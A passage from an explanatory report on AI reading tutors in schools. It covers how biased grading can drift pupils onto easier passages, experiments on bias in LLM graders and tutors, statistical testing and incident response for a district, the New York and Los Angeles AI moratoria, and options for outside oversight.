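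The proof rules out passages that are too easy, but not passages that are too hard to learn from. Ruling those out requires a target above σ(−ω), which is about 0.47. The result therefore holds only for targets between about 0.47 and 0.53, whereas Kamalov and colleagues allow any target below 0.53. With a target of 0.46, pupils whose answers the grader grades accurately would get passages too hard to learn from, while a 5% grading error rate would bring the other group back into the learning zone. The result also doesn't cover a tutor that aims for 80% success.

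Even slight extra harshness towards one group moves that group to easier passages without lowering its recorded success rate. This result is more general than the 5.7% figure, which a school should not treat as a safety limit for a real product.

### What the simulation found

Kamalov and colleagues then ran a simulation 50 times, with 10,000 learners each doing 100 exercises. All the learners' starting abilities came from the same distribution, but the grader marked some correct answers from a fifth of them as wrong. Learners gained gradually less from a passage the further its difficulty was from their ability, instead of gaining nothing beyond a fixed cutoff.

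At a 5% error rate, the affected learners ended with an average ability of 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the rest. At 15%, the gap was about 0.15. The table shows how much the result would change with fairer marking, a better estimator or the researchers' proposed remedy. The simple estimator is the one-line formula described at the start, and the neural network is a more complex estimator that learns from past records.

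| Correct answers wrongly failed | Ability gap, simple estimator | Ability gap, neural network | Ability gap, simple estimator with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.037 | −0.003 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.089 | −0.001 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 20% | 0.206 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| 30% | 0.306 | 0.086 | 0.089 |

With the neural network, no notable gap in ability appeared until the error rate reached about 15%. The network still underestimated the affected group at every error rate and gave it easier work. It may work less well with real pupils because its designers trained it on records from the same simulated world.

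The size of the harm also depends on assumptions about learning. When the researchers let learners progress at a quarter of the normal speed on unsuitable passages, the gap at a 5% error rate shrank to 0.008. The simulation also ties a pupil's chance of success less closely to difficulty than the proof does. With that setting, the formula gives a threshold of 4.0%, which is below the main simulation's 5% error rate. The paper calls 5% "just above" the threshold in one place and "just below" it in another.

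The damage to the records was greater than the damage to learning. At 5% error with the simple estimator, the tutor's average estimate for the affected learners was 0.59, when their true average was 0.88. Part of this gap was ordinary delay, since the tutor also estimated the other learners at 0.68 instead of 0.92. A school that used such estimates to form reading groups would place some pupils too low even if they had learned nearly as much as their classmates.

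To see whether graders make this kind of error, Kamalov and colleagues wrote 40 correct answers to science and arithmetic questions and rewrote each with features typical of second-language English. They gave both versions to three small open models and told them to ignore grammar and dialect. One model failed two of the 40 rewritten answers and none of the originals, and the other two models failed none.

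Two answers are very weak evidence, because even if wording made no difference, two disagreements would fall on the same side half the time, like two coin tosses. The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to its two possible verdicts to calculate how strongly it leaned towards "correct" for each answer. This figure was lower for the rewritten version of 38 of the 40 answers, which is slightly better evidence. Neither the simulation nor the grading test involved real pupils, so whether this kind of drift happens in classrooms is still unknown.

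### Harder questions as a remedy

The researchers' remedy is to check from time to time whether a pupil's ability is higher than the tutor's estimate. When the estimate has stayed well below that of comparable peers for five exercises in a row, the software sets a question slightly harder than the estimate. If the pupil passes, the software raises the estimate to at least the difficulty of that question. In the simulation, this nearly closed the gap at a 5% error rate and also helped unaffected learners who had fallen behind. Trying random difficulties, a common technique in machine learning, left almost the whole gap.

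The remedy works less well as marking gets worse, because the same grader marks the harder questions and wrongly fails some of the answers. Pupils also fail about half of these questions, which are close to the limit of the tutor's estimate of their ability. When Kamalov and colleagues assumed that each failure stopped learning for five exercises and lowered the estimate further, the gap at 15% error was 0.043 instead of 0.024. If a whole class writes in the dialect, nobody falls behind their peers and the check never starts. A version with a fixed cut-off, tested for such classes, left a gap of 0.098 at 15% error. Kamalov and colleagues also admit that the near-complete recovery is partly a product of their simplified model.

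A district could still ask its vendor for such a check, because an occasional harder passage adds little burden. But it should ask for fairer marking first, since that removes the cause.

### What experiments have found in graders, feedback and tutors

Evidence of uneven treatment by AI is much stronger than evidence of drift, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in non-native phrasing. Two large open models were told to ignore style and marked every version from 1 to 10.

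Both models gave the rewritten essays lower marks. Informal language lowered an essay's score by 1.9 points with one model and 1.2 with the other, and non-native phrasing lowered it by 1.35 and 0.9 points. For essays, Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a measure of how much the results vary, ranged from 0.64 to 4.25. By convention, 0.8 is large. In mathematics and programming, only one of 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant penalty.

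Each comparison rests on only 20 answers, all written by the researchers. An essay may also lose something of value when someone rewrites it in slang. This is hardly a concern for sums, where the penalty mostly disappeared. Pupils answer the reading tutor in a sentence or two of their own words, which falls somewhere between a sum and an essay, so the district has to measure the penalty in its own grader.

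Telling an AI grader to ignore dialect is evidently not enough. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which analyses many studies of AI marking of short answers, argues that instructions can refine a model's output but its original training remains the main influence on performance.

Good overall accuracy can also hide a bias. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) had an open model mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test for learners of English, by writers with 11 different first languages. The model put 77.8% of the essays in the same band as the official markers and was almost never more than one band out, but its scores were systematically too high or too low depending on the writer's first language. The essays came from real test-takers, so the result does not depend on artificially rewritten language.

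Written feedback can change even when the mark stays the same. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, changing only a sentence about the pupil. When that sentence said the pupil was still learning English, the comments focused more on spelling and grammar and less on evidence and argument. When it said the pupil was Black, the models gave more praise and less criticism.

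To measure the shift, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words most typical of each label. The label for English learners raised the share of such words from 4.9% to 8.7%, and the label "Black" raised it from 1.0% to 2.9%. Part of each increase comes from the method, because the researchers chose words that were more common under the label, but the examples they quote are still convincing. First names that suggested a pupil's race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects.

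This matters for the reading tutor because it keeps notes on each pupil. If the notes include the label "English learner" and the vendor puts that label in the model's instructions, pupils may get different feedback on identical work. The vendor can leave out labels the tutor does not need. A label such as "dyslexic" is harder to decide on, since it may lead to more useful help but also to lower expectations.

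Whole tutoring conversations vary too. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI tutors on questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A language model played the pupil in the same way each time, while the tutor received one fact about the pupil's gender, family income, first language or immigration background. A second model judged the teaching, for example whether the tutor recognised mistakes or gave the answer away. Three people had first checked this model's judgements on 180 of the tutors' replies.

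The researchers compared conversations about the same question and measured the difference on a scale from 0, where differences balance out, to 1, where every difference favours the same group. They treat 0.10 as large enough to matter. Information about first language had the largest effect, up to 0.28 in physics, followed by immigration at up to 0.22. Gender and income had smaller effects. These figures leave out the direction of each difference, so they do not show which group got the better teaching. Chance alone would also produce figures above zero.

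One of the five was the mathematics tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had trained to teach instead of giving away answers. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the general model it was made from. In physics, the training reduced the difference in the tone of corrections from 0.29 to 0.16 but increased the difference in recognising mistakes from 0.15 to 0.21. The effect of first language grew in all three subjects. An update that improves teaching on average can therefore make it less even, which is a good reason to repeat fairness tests after every update.

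The choice of cue also affects what a test finds. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the general models, hardly reacted to explicit labels, so a district that tested only labels would have passed it, but its physics teaching differed by 0.21 when the pupil's name suggested both gender and ethnicity.

Combinations of characteristics can produce larger differences than any single one. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues) found that nine models chose and wrote different material for different groups. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extended this to invented profiles of Indian and American students in science and mathematics. Stated income alone changed the difficulty of explanations, with an effect size (d) of 0.21 to 0.81. The difference between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 school grades. The researchers measured difficulty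 partly with readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length. A simpler explanation of calculus may be better, so this is evidence of unequal treatment but not necessarily of worse teaching.

Some tests have been reassuring. Before building AI features, UPchieve, a nonprofit that offers free tutoring by volunteers, tested whether language models reacted to the way students write, as it describes in *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*. UPchieve's team had expected serious bias and was "pleasantly surprised", according to Digital Promise's *How Three Organizations Are Using GenAI to Advance Equity* (2024). This is UPchieve's account of its own tests, and the models have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence about today's products. But it shows that a provider can run such tests before it builds anything. None of these experiments measured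 whether pupils learned less.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

The simplest test is to have both versions of the AI mark a fixed set of answers. The district can use pupils' old answers, if the contract permits it, or ask teachers to write new ones. Teachers first decide which answers are correct, without seeing the AI's marks. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* cites an experiment in which teachers were more likely to let a serious marking error stand if they believed an AI had made it.

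The vendor then runs the old version on the set twice, because a language model may mark the same answer differently from one run to the next. If the old version's two runs differ on three answers out of 200, a difference of three after the update is not evidence of a change. The district should count both the correct answers that the grader fails and the wrong answers that it passes. If it counted only the correct answers failed, a grader that passed everything would appear to make no errors. One of the three graders in the drift study failed no correct answers but accepted 30% of the wrong ones.

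A vendor that knows the answers can adjust its grader to pass the test, so the district keeps half of the test set secret and replaces some of it every year. The district can test the rule for choosing tasks in a similar way. Each week, the vendor runs the current rule on the same 20 invented pupil records and reports which passages it selects, so any change in the passages comes from the rule.

A matched-pair test checks directly for bias by using pairs of answers with the same content, one in standard English and one in dialect. It is best to start with real answers by pupils who speak the dialect and have a teacher who knows the dialect well write the standard versions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that software-generated dialect underestimates the effect of real dialect. In its tests, all six models preferred a standard English continuation even after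 a text in African American English.

Suppose the district tests a new grader on 160 pairs. In 11 pairs the grader fails only the dialect answer, and in one pair it fails only the standard answer. In the other 148 pairs both answers got the same verdict, so those pairs reveal no bias. If dialect made no difference, the grader would be equally likely to fail either answer in each of the 12 remaining pairs. The chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.6%, so the district can reasonably conclude that the grader penalises dialect.

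If the grader passes one version of an answer and fails the other in fewer than six pairs, even a completely one-sided result could be due to chance by the usual 5% standard. If it fails the dialect version but passes the standard English version in 5% of pairs, the district needs about 160 pairs to have a good chance of detecting the bias, so the 40 pairs in the drift study were too few.

### Following pupils over a term

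To see where a small error leads over time, which neither of these tests shows, the district can follow simulated pupils through a whole term on a test copy of the tutor. It creates 100 pairs of artificial twins. The twins in each pair answer correctly equally often at any given difficulty, but one writes in standard English and the other in dialect. The copy relearns its task rule after each simulated day, as the real tutor does every night. At ten passages per twin a day for 60 days, the copy marks 120,000 answers, close to the 126,000 requests Zhao and colleagues made to test a single commercial model.

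At the end, the district compares the passages the twins received. In the drift simulation, a 5% error rate lowered the average difficulty for affected learners by 0.07. The twins' progress matters less, because it follows from what the programmer assumed about learning. Zhao and colleagues point out that simulated students differ from real ones in the mistakes they make, their persistence and how they ask for help.

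To find out whether real pupils are learning, the director of assessment has to compare the tutor's figures with a reading test that the vendor did not design. Brookings describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Those who could use ChatGPT freely during mathematics practice solved more practice problems correctly, but their scores on a later test fell by 17%. A school that looked only at the practice problems would have called this a success, and a district that looked only at completions could misjudge the reading tutor in the same way.

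The director can also use the reading test to detect drift, by grouping pupils by test score and comparing the tutor's estimates within each group. If pupils who write in dialect have lower estimates than classmates with the same reading score, the tutor is probably underrating them. This works only if the reading test is itself fair. A multiple-choice test is safer here than a written one, since a marker cannot penalise pupils' spelling.

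The warning levels below are starting points that a district would adjust once it knew how much its own figures normally vary.

| Test | When | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | Before each update, and again on the live version | Six or more verdicts change, all in the same direction | Faults that grow slowly |
| Matched pairs | Before each update and once a term | A split with less than a 5% probability of being chance | Features of language that nobody included |
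| Simulated twins | Before each new model and once a term | Average difficulty differs by more than 0.05 | How real children react |
| Independent reading test | Three times a year | Completions rise but reading does not, or equal readers have unequal estimates | Anything that happened since the last test |

### How many answers a test needs

The district will also want to check the marking of its own pupils' work, because the pairs may not resemble what they write. It compares two unrelated groups of answers this time, which takes many more of them. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 10% of correct answers in standard English and 15% of those in dialect. The district wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. In the formula, these two choices become the standard values 0.84 and 1.96:

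n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The district needs about 680 correct answers from each group. The number rises quickly as the difference gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

If 5% of the pupils in a school of 400 write in a dialect, each of those 20 pupils would have to supply 34 correct answers, which would take only about a week at ten passages a day. But answers by one pupil resemble each other. If the grader marks a boy down for the way he spells, it will do so in most of his answers, so his 34 answers give the district less information than single answers from 34 children.

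Statisticians correct for the similarity between a pupil's answers by dividing the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per pupil and r measures the similarity from 0 to 1. If r is 0.1, ten answers from each of the 20 pupils count as only about 105 independent answers. The total would never count as more than 200, even if each pupil gave thousands of answers, so a single school of this size cannot run the test.

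The table shows what different groups of schools could detect with ten correct answers from each dialect writer and the same number from other pupils.

| | Pupils who write in dialect | Equivalent independent answers | Smallest rise from 10% that the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One school of 400 pupils | 20 | 105 | To 24% |
| A district of 1,500 | 75 | 395 | To 17% |
| Two such districts together | 150 | 790 | To 15% |
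| A district of 20,000 | 1,000 | 5,260 | To 12% |

Two small districts can therefore combine their pupils' answers to run a test that neither could run alone, provided that they use the same version of the tutor. They would need about 1,300 correct answers from each group. If a teacher takes a minute per answer and earns $50 an hour, marking 2,600 answers costs around $2,200. If pupils get only half their answers right, teachers must read twice as many to find enough correct ones. A small school on its own does better with matched pairs, which it can borrow from other schools because the pairs require no answers from its own pupils.

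Brookings proposes a permanent form of pooling, in which a network of volunteer districts tries out new tools every term. A tool would have to pass two evaluations in a row by an independent body before a whole district adopted it, and the state would then audit it every year. The trials would suit a new product, but yearly audits would be too infrequent for this tutor, which relearns its rule 365 times between them. Its schools would depend on the continuous monitoring that Brookings also recommends.

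### False alarms

A test with a 5% false alarm rate has a one in 20 chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. A district that checks four school subjects for five features of language makes 20 comparisons. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% across those comparisons, and 84% for a single test repeated weekly over a 36-week school year. False alarms may keep pupils off a better version and teach staff to ignore warnings.

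The district can set a stricter standard for each comparison. With 20 comparisons, it would accept only a 0.25% risk of a false alarm in each, but the sample would grow from about 680 answers per group to 1,300. Repeating a test that raised an alarm, using fresh answers, often takes fewer answers overall. The same comparison has a one in 400 chance of giving two false alarms in a row. The district can keep a new version on hold during the second test with little disadvantage. If the version is already in use, the district has to weigh the delay against the harm to pupils.

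The test itself may cause an observed difference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which examines how researchers test AI decisions for bias, found that verdicts changed with the wording of the test and the order of its items. An overseer should therefore run part of the test with different instructions and in a different order. If the difference disappears, it probably came from the test. The paper also cautions against treating a clean result as a certificate of fairness, because a test can miss small differences and cues it did not include. A test with 80% power also misses one in five of the differences it is meant to find.

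A fair grader can still give groups unequal marks, because pupils who are still learning English may misunderstand more passages and give more wrong answers. The district therefore compares the grader's error rates on answers that teachers consider correct. Teachers can be biased as well, and Tan and colleagues note that the patterns in AI feedback resemble those that earlier research found in teachers. So at least two teachers should separately judge the same sample of answers, and one of them should know the dialect.

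### When the school does not know who belongs to which group

Schools rarely record who writes in a dialect, and may have good legal reasons not to record ethnic origin. Guessing ethnic origin from pupils' names is a poor substitute. Zhao and colleagues, who used names to test AI tutors, warn that names are unreliable evidence of anyone's background.

Matched pairs avoid the need to classify pupils by dialect because the testers know which answer is in dialect. For pupils' real work, teachers can label the answers instead of the pupils. They mark any answer that contains certain features, such as a missing article or a dialect verb form, and the district compares error rates for answers with and without these features. A boy who writes in dialect on Monday and in standard English on Tuesday then has answers in both groups.

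The district can also start from the pupils the tutor seems to underrate. It lists those whose estimates from the tutor are furthest below their reading scores and asks teachers to look for something these pupils' answers have in common. The explanation may be something nobody would have tested for, such as very short answers or a habit of writing in capitals. Some pupils will be on the list by chance, so the district has to check any pattern on new answers.

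This search matters because a low average error rate can hide serious harm to a few learners. In one version of the simulation, Kamalov and colleagues gave each learner a different error rate, averaging 5%, instead of dividing learners into groups. The most affected fifth had an average error rate of about 16% and ended with an ability gap of 0.14, nearly four times the gap in the main simulation. A district that knew only the overall average would have expected a gap of about 0.04.

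Small groups remain the hardest to test. If 5% of the pupils in the large district write in dialect and a tenth of those have a learning disability, only 100 of its 20,000 pupils belong to both groups. Ten answers from each of them are equivalent to about 530 independent answers, fewer than the sample size calculated above. Gupta and colleagues found the largest differences in such combinations. The district would have to pool results with others, or have a teacher read the work of these 100 pupils without waiting for a statistical result.

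## Stopping a changed system, repairing the harm and bringing in outside oversight

When a test or complaint shows that the reading tutor has changed without approval, the district has to stop the harm while preserving the evidence. An engineer who rushes to fix the fault may overwrite the records that show which pupils it affected.

### Three weeks of harsh marking

Suppose that on Monday 13 September one of the vendor's engineers rewrites the grader's instructions so that it accepts only complete sentences. The change control plan requires notice and a retest, but the engineer treats the edit as a minor fix. The grader starts rejecting a fifth of the correct answers from the 1,000 pupils who write in a dialect. The limits on easy tasks do not catch this, because 1,000 of the district's 20,000 pupils barely move its average, and the limit for a single pupil is measured over four weeks.

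On Friday 1 October, the fifteenth school day, a teacher tells her principal that the tutor keeps marking four pupils' right answers wrong. That afternoon the vendor runs the fixed set of 200 answers through the live tutor, which rejects 11 correct answers that the approved version accepted. The district then follows its response plan.

| Date | Action | Who can take it | What a delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
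| Friday 1 October | Save the logs, the pupils' answers and the current version | Vendor's head of engineering, with a copy to the district | A hasty repair may overwrite the evidence |
| Friday 1 October | Limit or suspend use | District superintendent | 10,000 badly matched passages a day |
| Tuesday 5 October | Restore the approved version and test it | Vendor's head of engineering | Pupils wait longer for normal lessons |
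| Tuesday 5 October | Tell families, the state education department and other customers | Superintendent; vendor for its other customers | Parents act on wrong reading levels, and other districts keep the fault |
| Friday 8 October | Mark the stored answers again and list affected pupils | Vendor, with checks by the director of assessment | Nobody knows who needs help |
| Friday 15 October | Retest the listed pupils | Director of assessment and principals | Pupils work from uncertain estimates |
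| Friday 22 October | Correct other records and begin extra lessons | School principals | Pupils stay in the wrong reading groups |

The saved records should include the exact model version, the grader's instructions, and every answer with its mark and the difficulty of the passage. The district also checks the vendor's change log for September. If the edit isn't in the log, the vendor has broken the plan a second time by failing to record it.

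Suspending the tutor is the hardest decision. The superintendent could block it on the district's network within the hour, even if the vendor objected, but all 20,000 pupils would lose their practice. In the earlier worked example, a pupil learned 2.4 units of reading from ten tasks from an even mix and 1.8 from ten easy ones. An affected pupil therefore loses about 0.6 units a day, or the full 2.4 if the passages are too easy to teach her anything. If the tutor stays on, the 1,000 affected pupils together lose between 600 and 2,400 units a day, compared with up to 48,000 across all pupils if it is suspended and schools have nothing to put in its place.

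A total like this will nearly always favour leaving the tutor on, because a small group bears all the harm of waiting. The superintendent chooses a partial suspension. The tutor keeps supplying passages at each pupil's 10 September level, but it stops marking and stores answers for later. Pupils lose instant feedback for a day or two. The 240 pupils with disabilities who rely on the tutor to read texts aloud keep that function, which their schools have a legal duty to provide. A full suspension would make more sense if the tutor were leaking data or giving dangerous advice, or if the vendor could not explain what had changed.

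On Tuesday the vendor restores the old instructions and the task rule it saved on 10 September, because the newer rule has learned from three weeks of distorted results. The director of assessment reruns the fixed answers and the matched pairs before marking resumes. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in about a day, but for a tutor, restoring the old version only prevents further damage.

The superintendent sends the first letter to every family that day, before the district knows whose children the fault affected. Some parents may already have hired a private tutor or scolded a child because of a falling reading level. In the letter, the superintendent gives the dates, explains the fault in two sentences and promises a second letter to affected families by 8 October. American law does not generally require anyone to report a marking fault, but the superintendent informs the state and asks the vendor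 to warn its other customers, who probably received the same instructions.

### Finding the affected pupils and repairing their records

The vendor starts from the ability estimates of 10 September, has the approved grader re-mark all the answers stored since then, and applies the usual update after each one. Restoring the old estimates alone would leave out the real progress most pupils have made since. At ten passages a day, 20,000 pupils produce three million answers in fifteen days. Re-marking them costs $3,000, assuming a tenth of a cent per answer.

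Some verdicts will change by chance even for unaffected pupils. If 1.5% of verdicts change between runs, half of them in the pupil's favour, a pupil with 150 answers gains about one correct answer. Affected pupils gave at least 75 correct answers on average and lost a fifth of them, so they get back an average of 15 or more.

The district can therefore list every pupil who gets back at least six answers. Chance alone would put about 20 of the other 19,000 pupils on the list, and the list would miss only a few of the 1,000. Real pupils vary more than this because some use dialect only occasionally, so teachers can add names. The district also doesn't need a record of who writes in a dialect.

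Every pupil on the list takes a 20-minute multiple-choice reading test. Re-marking their answers from the three weeks corrects the grader's errors, but they spent most of that time on texts well below their level, so those answers show little about how hard a text they could manage.

By this time the low estimates have spread to other records. Teachers may have moved pupils into lower reading groups, quoted the level in a report or referred a child for extra help. The tutor's notes may also describe a capable pupil as struggling. If 140 pupils have changed groups since 13 September, their principals review each move, because some teachers will have had other reasons for making it. The district keeps the old figure beside the corrected one, with a date and an explanation.

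Parents can also use FERPA, the federal law on school records, to ask a school to amend a record they consider inaccurate, and they are entitled to a hearing if it refuses. EU and UK data protection law goes further by normally requiring a school that corrects personal data to pass the correction on to anyone who received the wrong version.

Correcting the records does not make up for the reading practice pupils lost. Over 15 days, each affected pupil lost between 9 and 36 units, or roughly four to 15 days of normal progress. Her test result helps show which figure is closer. If teachers make up the lost practice in half-hour sessions for groups of five, at $50 an hour, the district pays between $20,000 and $75,000. The contract waives three weeks of fees. At $12 a pupil for a 36-week year, that comes to $20,000, which covers only the lowest estimate.

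### New York and Los Angeles

In the autumn of 2026, the two largest school systems in the United States stopped many AI tools as a precaution. Neither had found a product that had changed its goals, but their experience shows what happens when an authority switches off tools that schools already use.

On 2 September, eight days before term, New York Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' direct use of generative AI from preschool through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the school system, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). High schools may apply to pilot five products, with at most 50,000 students and five classes per school. The city bans companion chatbots in every grade. It makes exceptions for assistive technology, pupils learning English and career courses such as computer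 science.

According to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), the city said it was disabling AI features in 38 products under citywide contracts. One of the products is Amira, a reading tutor used in 222 schools and the closest real counterpart to the invented tutor. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, said schools would stop using any product whose AI could not be turned off.

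Mamdani gave his reasons at a press conference (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). He argued that children need teachers and have to struggle with hard problems themselves, and that vendors put profit first. He said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for younger pupils, apart from research sponsored by AI companies. A council member added that he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were talking to AI programs to learn to read. State assembly member Jo Anne Simon, a supporter, did raise the danger of systems that depart from their design, but she cited a report on OpenAI's models, not on a school product.

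The first practical problem was that nobody had a reliable inventory of the AI in schools. City officials admitted they had little hard data on its use across 1,600 schools and declined to release a survey on the subject. Brady said the publisher HMH would turn off the AI in its reading programme, but an HMH spokesperson told Chalkbeat that the company's elementary curriculum contained no AI for pupils to use. Officials also did not explain how they would check that a vendor had removed the AI from a product.

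Los Angeles went further and quietly blocked generative AI for all grades. Senior administrators did this on their own authority after the school board voted in June to limit screen time. Board members learned of the block at a committee meeting on 2 September, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026). Board member Nick Melvoin did not object to the block but expressed "some discomfort" that the board had not authorised it. *Es oficial, Los Ángeles prohíbe el uso de IA en escuelas*, published by El Comercio, reports that the block affects about 378,000 pupils. Before the block, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital responsibility.

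The block covers school devices and accounts, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the chatbots inside Google's classroom tools. Pupils still see AI summaries at the top of search results. bzh.life's *Школярам Лос-Анджелеса заблокували ШІ на навчальних пристроях*, citing the New York Times, reports that the district is technically unable to turn these off completely. La Nación's *Los Ángeles prohíbe el uso de la IA en las escuelas* instead reports that the district distinguishes the summaries from chatbots. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Education Week (2026) that switching off generative AI for whole schools is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

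A ban on pupils' use of AI also does not cover AI marking, which the authority must ban separately if it wants to stop it. New York forbids teachers to use AI for grading. In Los Angeles, La Nación reports, teachers may use Gemini and Copilot to correct work, so AI may still be used to mark the essays of pupils who are not allowed to use it themselves.

Critics attacked the New York policy from both sides. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, told Chalkbeat that a blanket ban was "not the right call", because teachers were already using such tools to give pupils faster feedback. Campaigners had wanted two years instead of one. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, quoted in The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC*, thought one year was far too short for an evaluation and wanted companies to prove that their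 products are safe and teach children. Michael Mulgrew, the teachers' union president, worried that schools would have to work out for themselves which products complied. The city named no penalty and relies on principals and teachers to enforce the policy. In October, LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reported that education experts and students had mixed reactions to the Los Angeles restrictions as well.

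New York plans to review every technology product in its schools and to bar those that are not essential to learning. It has also promised a Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators and experts. The coalition's recommendations are due in April 2027, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Samuels, the schools chancellor, describes the evaluation planned for the high-school pilots as "limited". His staff currently review products for privacy and security, but not for bias or whether pupils learn. He has committed to adding both.

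The moratorium could produce useful evidence about Amira. The city could compare reading scores in the 222 schools that used it with scores in similar schools that did not, since the new limits on screen time apply to both. But the comparison requires good records of who used Amira and how much, and neither the announcement nor the chancellor's policy page mentions saving the logs of disabled products. If vendors delete those logs, the city will not know what the tools had been doing before it stopped them.

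### When the vendor no longer exists

The plan for the reading tutor depends on a vendor that can restore old versions and mark answers again, but a vendor may not stay in business long enough to do so. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched "Ed", a chatbot that was supposed to guide each pupil through school, built by a small company called AllHere. By mid-June AllHere had put most of its staff on unpaid leave because of its finances, and the district switched the chatbot off. The company filed for bankruptcy that summer.

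A former AllHere manager alleged that the chatbot had shared pupils' personal information with other companies unnecessarily. *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) presents misuse of the data as fact, but the news report it links to attributes the claim to this manager. Whether or not the allegation was true, the engineers who could have traced the data were leaving, and the district could no longer ask the company to fix anything.

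Ed is not known to have drifted from its purpose, and it ran too briefly to build up years of estimates. A reading tutor would leave more of them. If its vendor collapsed on 1 October, the district could still stop using the tutor, tell families and test pupils, but nobody could restore the approved grader. Having teachers mark 20 stored answers for each of the 1,000 affected pupils would take 333 hours at a minute per answer and cost nearly $17,000. The 20-minute test would be cheaper and more informative.

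The monthly copy of the vendor's log should therefore include pupils' answers and marks. Some buyers also use escrow, in which a third party holds the vendor's software and releases it if the vendor fails. Escrow is a weak safeguard for a tutor that runs on another company's model, because the district would have to hire engineers, rent servers and sign its own contract with the model developer before pupils could use the tutor.

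### Who else could watch the tutor

Outside bodies can do some of the work that a single district cannot. They differ mainly in who pays them, how much they can see and whether they check the system again after an update. The table shows how each usually works, though a law or contract can change the details.

| Structure | Who usually pays | What its staff or members can see | What they can compel | Do they look again after an update? |
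|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Vendor | Mostly documents from the vendor | Loss of the certificate | At renewal, often once a year |
| Independent audit | Vendor, school authority or government | The system and its logs, if a contract or law gives access | Nothing without a contract or law behind them | Only if somebody orders another audit |
| Shared testing by a state or group of districts | State or member districts | The product's output and pupils' results | Members can refuse to buy or renew | Yes, if tests run on a schedule |
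| Incident reporting | Government | Problems that people notice and report | A regulator may investigate | Yes, when somebody complains |
| Board with parents and teachers | School authority | What families experience, and what the vendor discloses | Suspension, if the board has a binding vote | Whenever members ask |
| Approval before sale | Government, often with fees from vendors | Whatever the law makes vendors submit | Keeping a product off the market | Only for changes that need fresh approval |

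Certification is the cheapest option for schools but the easiest to satisfy on paper. The EDDS Institute compared emerging certification schemes around the world and found strong commitments to safety and children's rights but weak means of checking or enforcing them. The institute may have an interest in this finding because it conducts audits itself, but an older case supports it. TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites, including children's sites. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. Even a certifier that did every yearly check would probably have missed the edit of 13 September.

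Auditors can look inside a product, but somebody has to act on their findings. The EDDS Institute kept its ten vendors anonymous because of legal and market sensitivity, so a school could not find out whether its own product had failed. Requiring audits does not guarantee that they happen. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it.

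Shared testing suits changing products better, because a state or consortium can run the same answers through the live product every week. Weekly tests would have caught the edit by 20 September, when pupils had lost five days instead of fifteen. New York's high-school pilots are a limited example of shared testing, in which one central office chose the tools and will evaluate them for many schools. Erin Mote, head of the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, told K-12 Dive that such local evidence is necessary to judge whether screen time is worthwhile. No results are available yet. Because schools volunteer for the pilots, the city will need comparison classes. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to offer districts technical help and hold vendors to account, which would spread the cost beyond large cities.

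An incident-reporting scheme depends on people noticing the harm. The federation cites an AI camera system in Baltimore County's schools that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. That error became public because police responded, but a wrong mark on a reading exercise is easier to miss. Britain's Yellow Card scheme for medicines addresses a similar problem. Since 1964 doctors, and later patients, have reported suspected side effects to a national body, which can find patterns that no single doctor would see. Pupils and teachers could report suspicious marks in the same way. At present, a New York parent with a concern about an AI tool can only go to local bodies: the school, its leadership team or the local education council.

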